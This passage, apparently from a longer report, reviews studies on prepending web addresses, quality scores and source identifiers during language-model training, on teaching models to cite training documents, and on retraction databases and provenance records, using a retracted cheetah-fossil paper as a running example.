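The researchers replaced each address with a random string to test whether the meaning of the addresses mattered. The average score was still 56.7 per cent. They conclude that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This fits the experiments on implicit meta-learning, in which the tags were also random strings. It also means that an address can't distinguish between documents in the same group. A retracted paper on a journal's website has the same site name in front of it as thousands of sound papers, so the name gives the model no sign of the retraction.

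Two follow-up studies compared addresses with other information about a document. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A model trained with full web addresses matched the standard model after 60 billion tokens. Coarse quality scores and broad topic labels gave no such gain. Addresses helped when the prompt included five worked examples but barely helped when it had none. The team also tried Gao and colleagues' two-stage recipe and found no improvement over standard training, possibly because the data and tests were different.

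Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) then tried finer labels in *Beyond URLs*. The coarse quality score had only three levels, because the data set had already excluded the worst pages. The fine score used the same ratings to one decimal place. With the fine score, training on 60 billion tokens again matched the average score on nine tests reached after the full 100 billion.

| Placed before each document | Average score |
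|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 |
| Broad topic and format | 46.7 |
| Specific topic and format | 47.3 |
| The same five blank tokens every time | 47.1 |

The last row is a reason for caution, because five blank tokens, which carry no information about a document, produced more than half the gain of a fine quality score. Combining addresses with fine quality scores gave no additional benefit by the end of training.

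These experiments measure how quickly a model gains general skill, not whether it treats refuted claims as false. The quality scores rate how educational a page is, so a retracted paper can score highly. One of the ten tests that Gao and colleagues used, TruthfulQA, comes closer because its questions cover popular misconceptions. The TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent with addresses, but a standard model trained on 80 billion more tokens reached 37.8, so the improvement may reflect better general knowledge.

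*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tests more directly whether a document's source affects which of two competing facts a model gives. It uses facts that vary by country, such as when the school year starts, which is September in the United States but not in Australia. The researchers trained models on news articles with or without the web address, country and continent in front. They then asked each of 1,700 questions twice, naming a different country in the prompt each time, and counted how often the model's preference moved towards the right answer for both. For models with 3 billion weights, the rate was 21.4 per cent without the labels in training and 24.1 per cent with them. Both facts in each pair are true somewhere, so the study doesn't show that a model would learn to reject what an unreliable source claims.

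### Teaching a model to name its source

A label before the text affects what the model writes, but the user never sees the label. *Source-aware training* teaches the model to name the document that supports its answer. The user or a program could then check whether that document has been refuted or retracted.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested this with a model of 1.1 billion weights and 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They first trained the model on all the documents with their identifiers. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite their identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

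Placing the identifier once, at the start or end of a document, mostly failed. The model learned to connect the identifier with the whole document, but each question was about a single fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3 per cent of the questions it answered correctly. Repeating the identifier made the text about 80 per cent longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Another version needed the identifier only once, at the end, but the model had to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Both versions relied on extra copies of each document with the sentences in a different order.

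Teaching a model to cite its sources is harder with real documents. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used Wikipedia, ordinary web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, with titles as identifiers. When they only added the title at the end of each text, 2.4 per cent of a 7-billion-weight model's citations for questions about scientific papers were correct. They then generated practice questions, some asking for facts from a named document and others asking for the documents behind a set of facts. This raised the share to 32.6 per cent, but required about seven times as much generated text as the original documents contained. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93.0 per cent for its answers on the same papers and 0.0 per cent for its citations.

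Repeating the documents was no substitute for this practice. In a separate test on the invented documents, more repetition raised the model's accuracy at naming a document from its full text, from 27.0 to 74.6 per cent, but lowered its accuracy at naming the source of its own answers, from 7.8 to 6.0 per cent. With the practice questions, the model reached 95.2 per cent on the first task and 54.2 per cent on the second.

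For refuted claims, the main advantage is that the verdict no longer has to be in the weights. If a model answers that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest cheetah and cites the 2008 paper, a program can look up the paper and add that its author retracted it. This would work even if the retraction came after training. Neither study tried this, and because about a third of citations were correct, the program would often check the wrong paper. Even a correct citation shows only that the document supports the answer, since the model may have learned the claim from another source, such as a news story.

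### Records outside the model

Any such check needs a reliable record of a document's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and how its standing has changed since. For research papers, much of this record already exists. Publishers register articles and retraction notices with Crossref, an organisation that manages DOIs, and can link each notice to the article it retracts. Crossref also distributes Retraction Watch's database for free. The catalogue OpenAlex had flagged nearly all of the retracted papers in Gracia's sample.

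The record also has to include the reason for a retraction. A developer who put a "bad" tag on every retracted paper, including the plagiarised ones, would train the model to doubt some true results.

Rumours and failed replications have no register of comparable quality. Fact-checkers publish verdicts on claims, but a claim has no DOI, so a program has to recognise the claim each time it is reworded.

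Records of the training data itself are much less detailed. Maini and colleagues propose that every released data set come with a report card showing how many documents received each safety score and how often harmful phrases occur. A similar card could show how many retracted papers a collection contains, how many of the copies mention the retraction, and when someone last checked the collection against a retraction database. Gracia's count for peS2o shows that outsiders can produce such figures when the collection is public.

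The EU's AI Act requires less than that. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training", a duty that Huang and colleagues cite as a motive for their work. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can state that they trained a model on scientific papers without listing the papers, so they needn't disclose whether a particular retracted paper was included.

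### From a journal notice to an answer

The cheetah paper shows how many steps the record has to pass through intact. The table describes what could go wrong at each step, for any model.

| Step | What would keep the verdict attached | How the record can break |
|---|---|---|
| The journal retracts the paper | The notice names the paper and gives the reason | News stories and papers that repeat the finding stay as they were |
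| Databases record the retraction | An entry links the notice to the paper's DOI | A copy without a DOI matches no entry |
| A developer prepares the text | A program looks up each paper and adds the verdict | The copy is too old, or a filter removes the notice |
| The model trains | Other texts make the verdict useful for prediction | The model internalises the claim despite the verdict |
| Training ends | The developer keeps checking the databases | Later retractions don't change the weights |
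| A user asks about early cheetahs | The model gives the verdict, or cites the paper so that a program can check it | The question doesn't bring out the verdict, or the model cites the wrong paper |

The first break is the hardest to fix with databases alone. Live Science's story about the skull is not a retracted paper, so a search for retracted DOIs would miss it. A developer would have to start from the retraction, search the collection for the species name and attach the verdict to every page that repeats the claim. Many findings have no distinctive name to search for.

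If the journal had waited until 2026 to retract the paper, a model trained in 2025 could still be wrong even with perfect records. Searching the web before answering would help if the search found the notice, but it could just as well find the Live Science story. It would be more dependable for the developer to keep a list of the documents the model trained on, compare it with the retraction databases every month, and test the model on the claim in each new match. If the model repeated the claim, the developer could add the notice to the prompt whenever the subject came up, since models usually recognise a retraction when shown the notice. The developer could then train the next model on a corrected copy.

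This depends on keeping each document's DOI or web address throughout data preparation. A developer who discarded them while cleaning the text would have to search the entire collection for each new retraction, using only the paper's title and wording.
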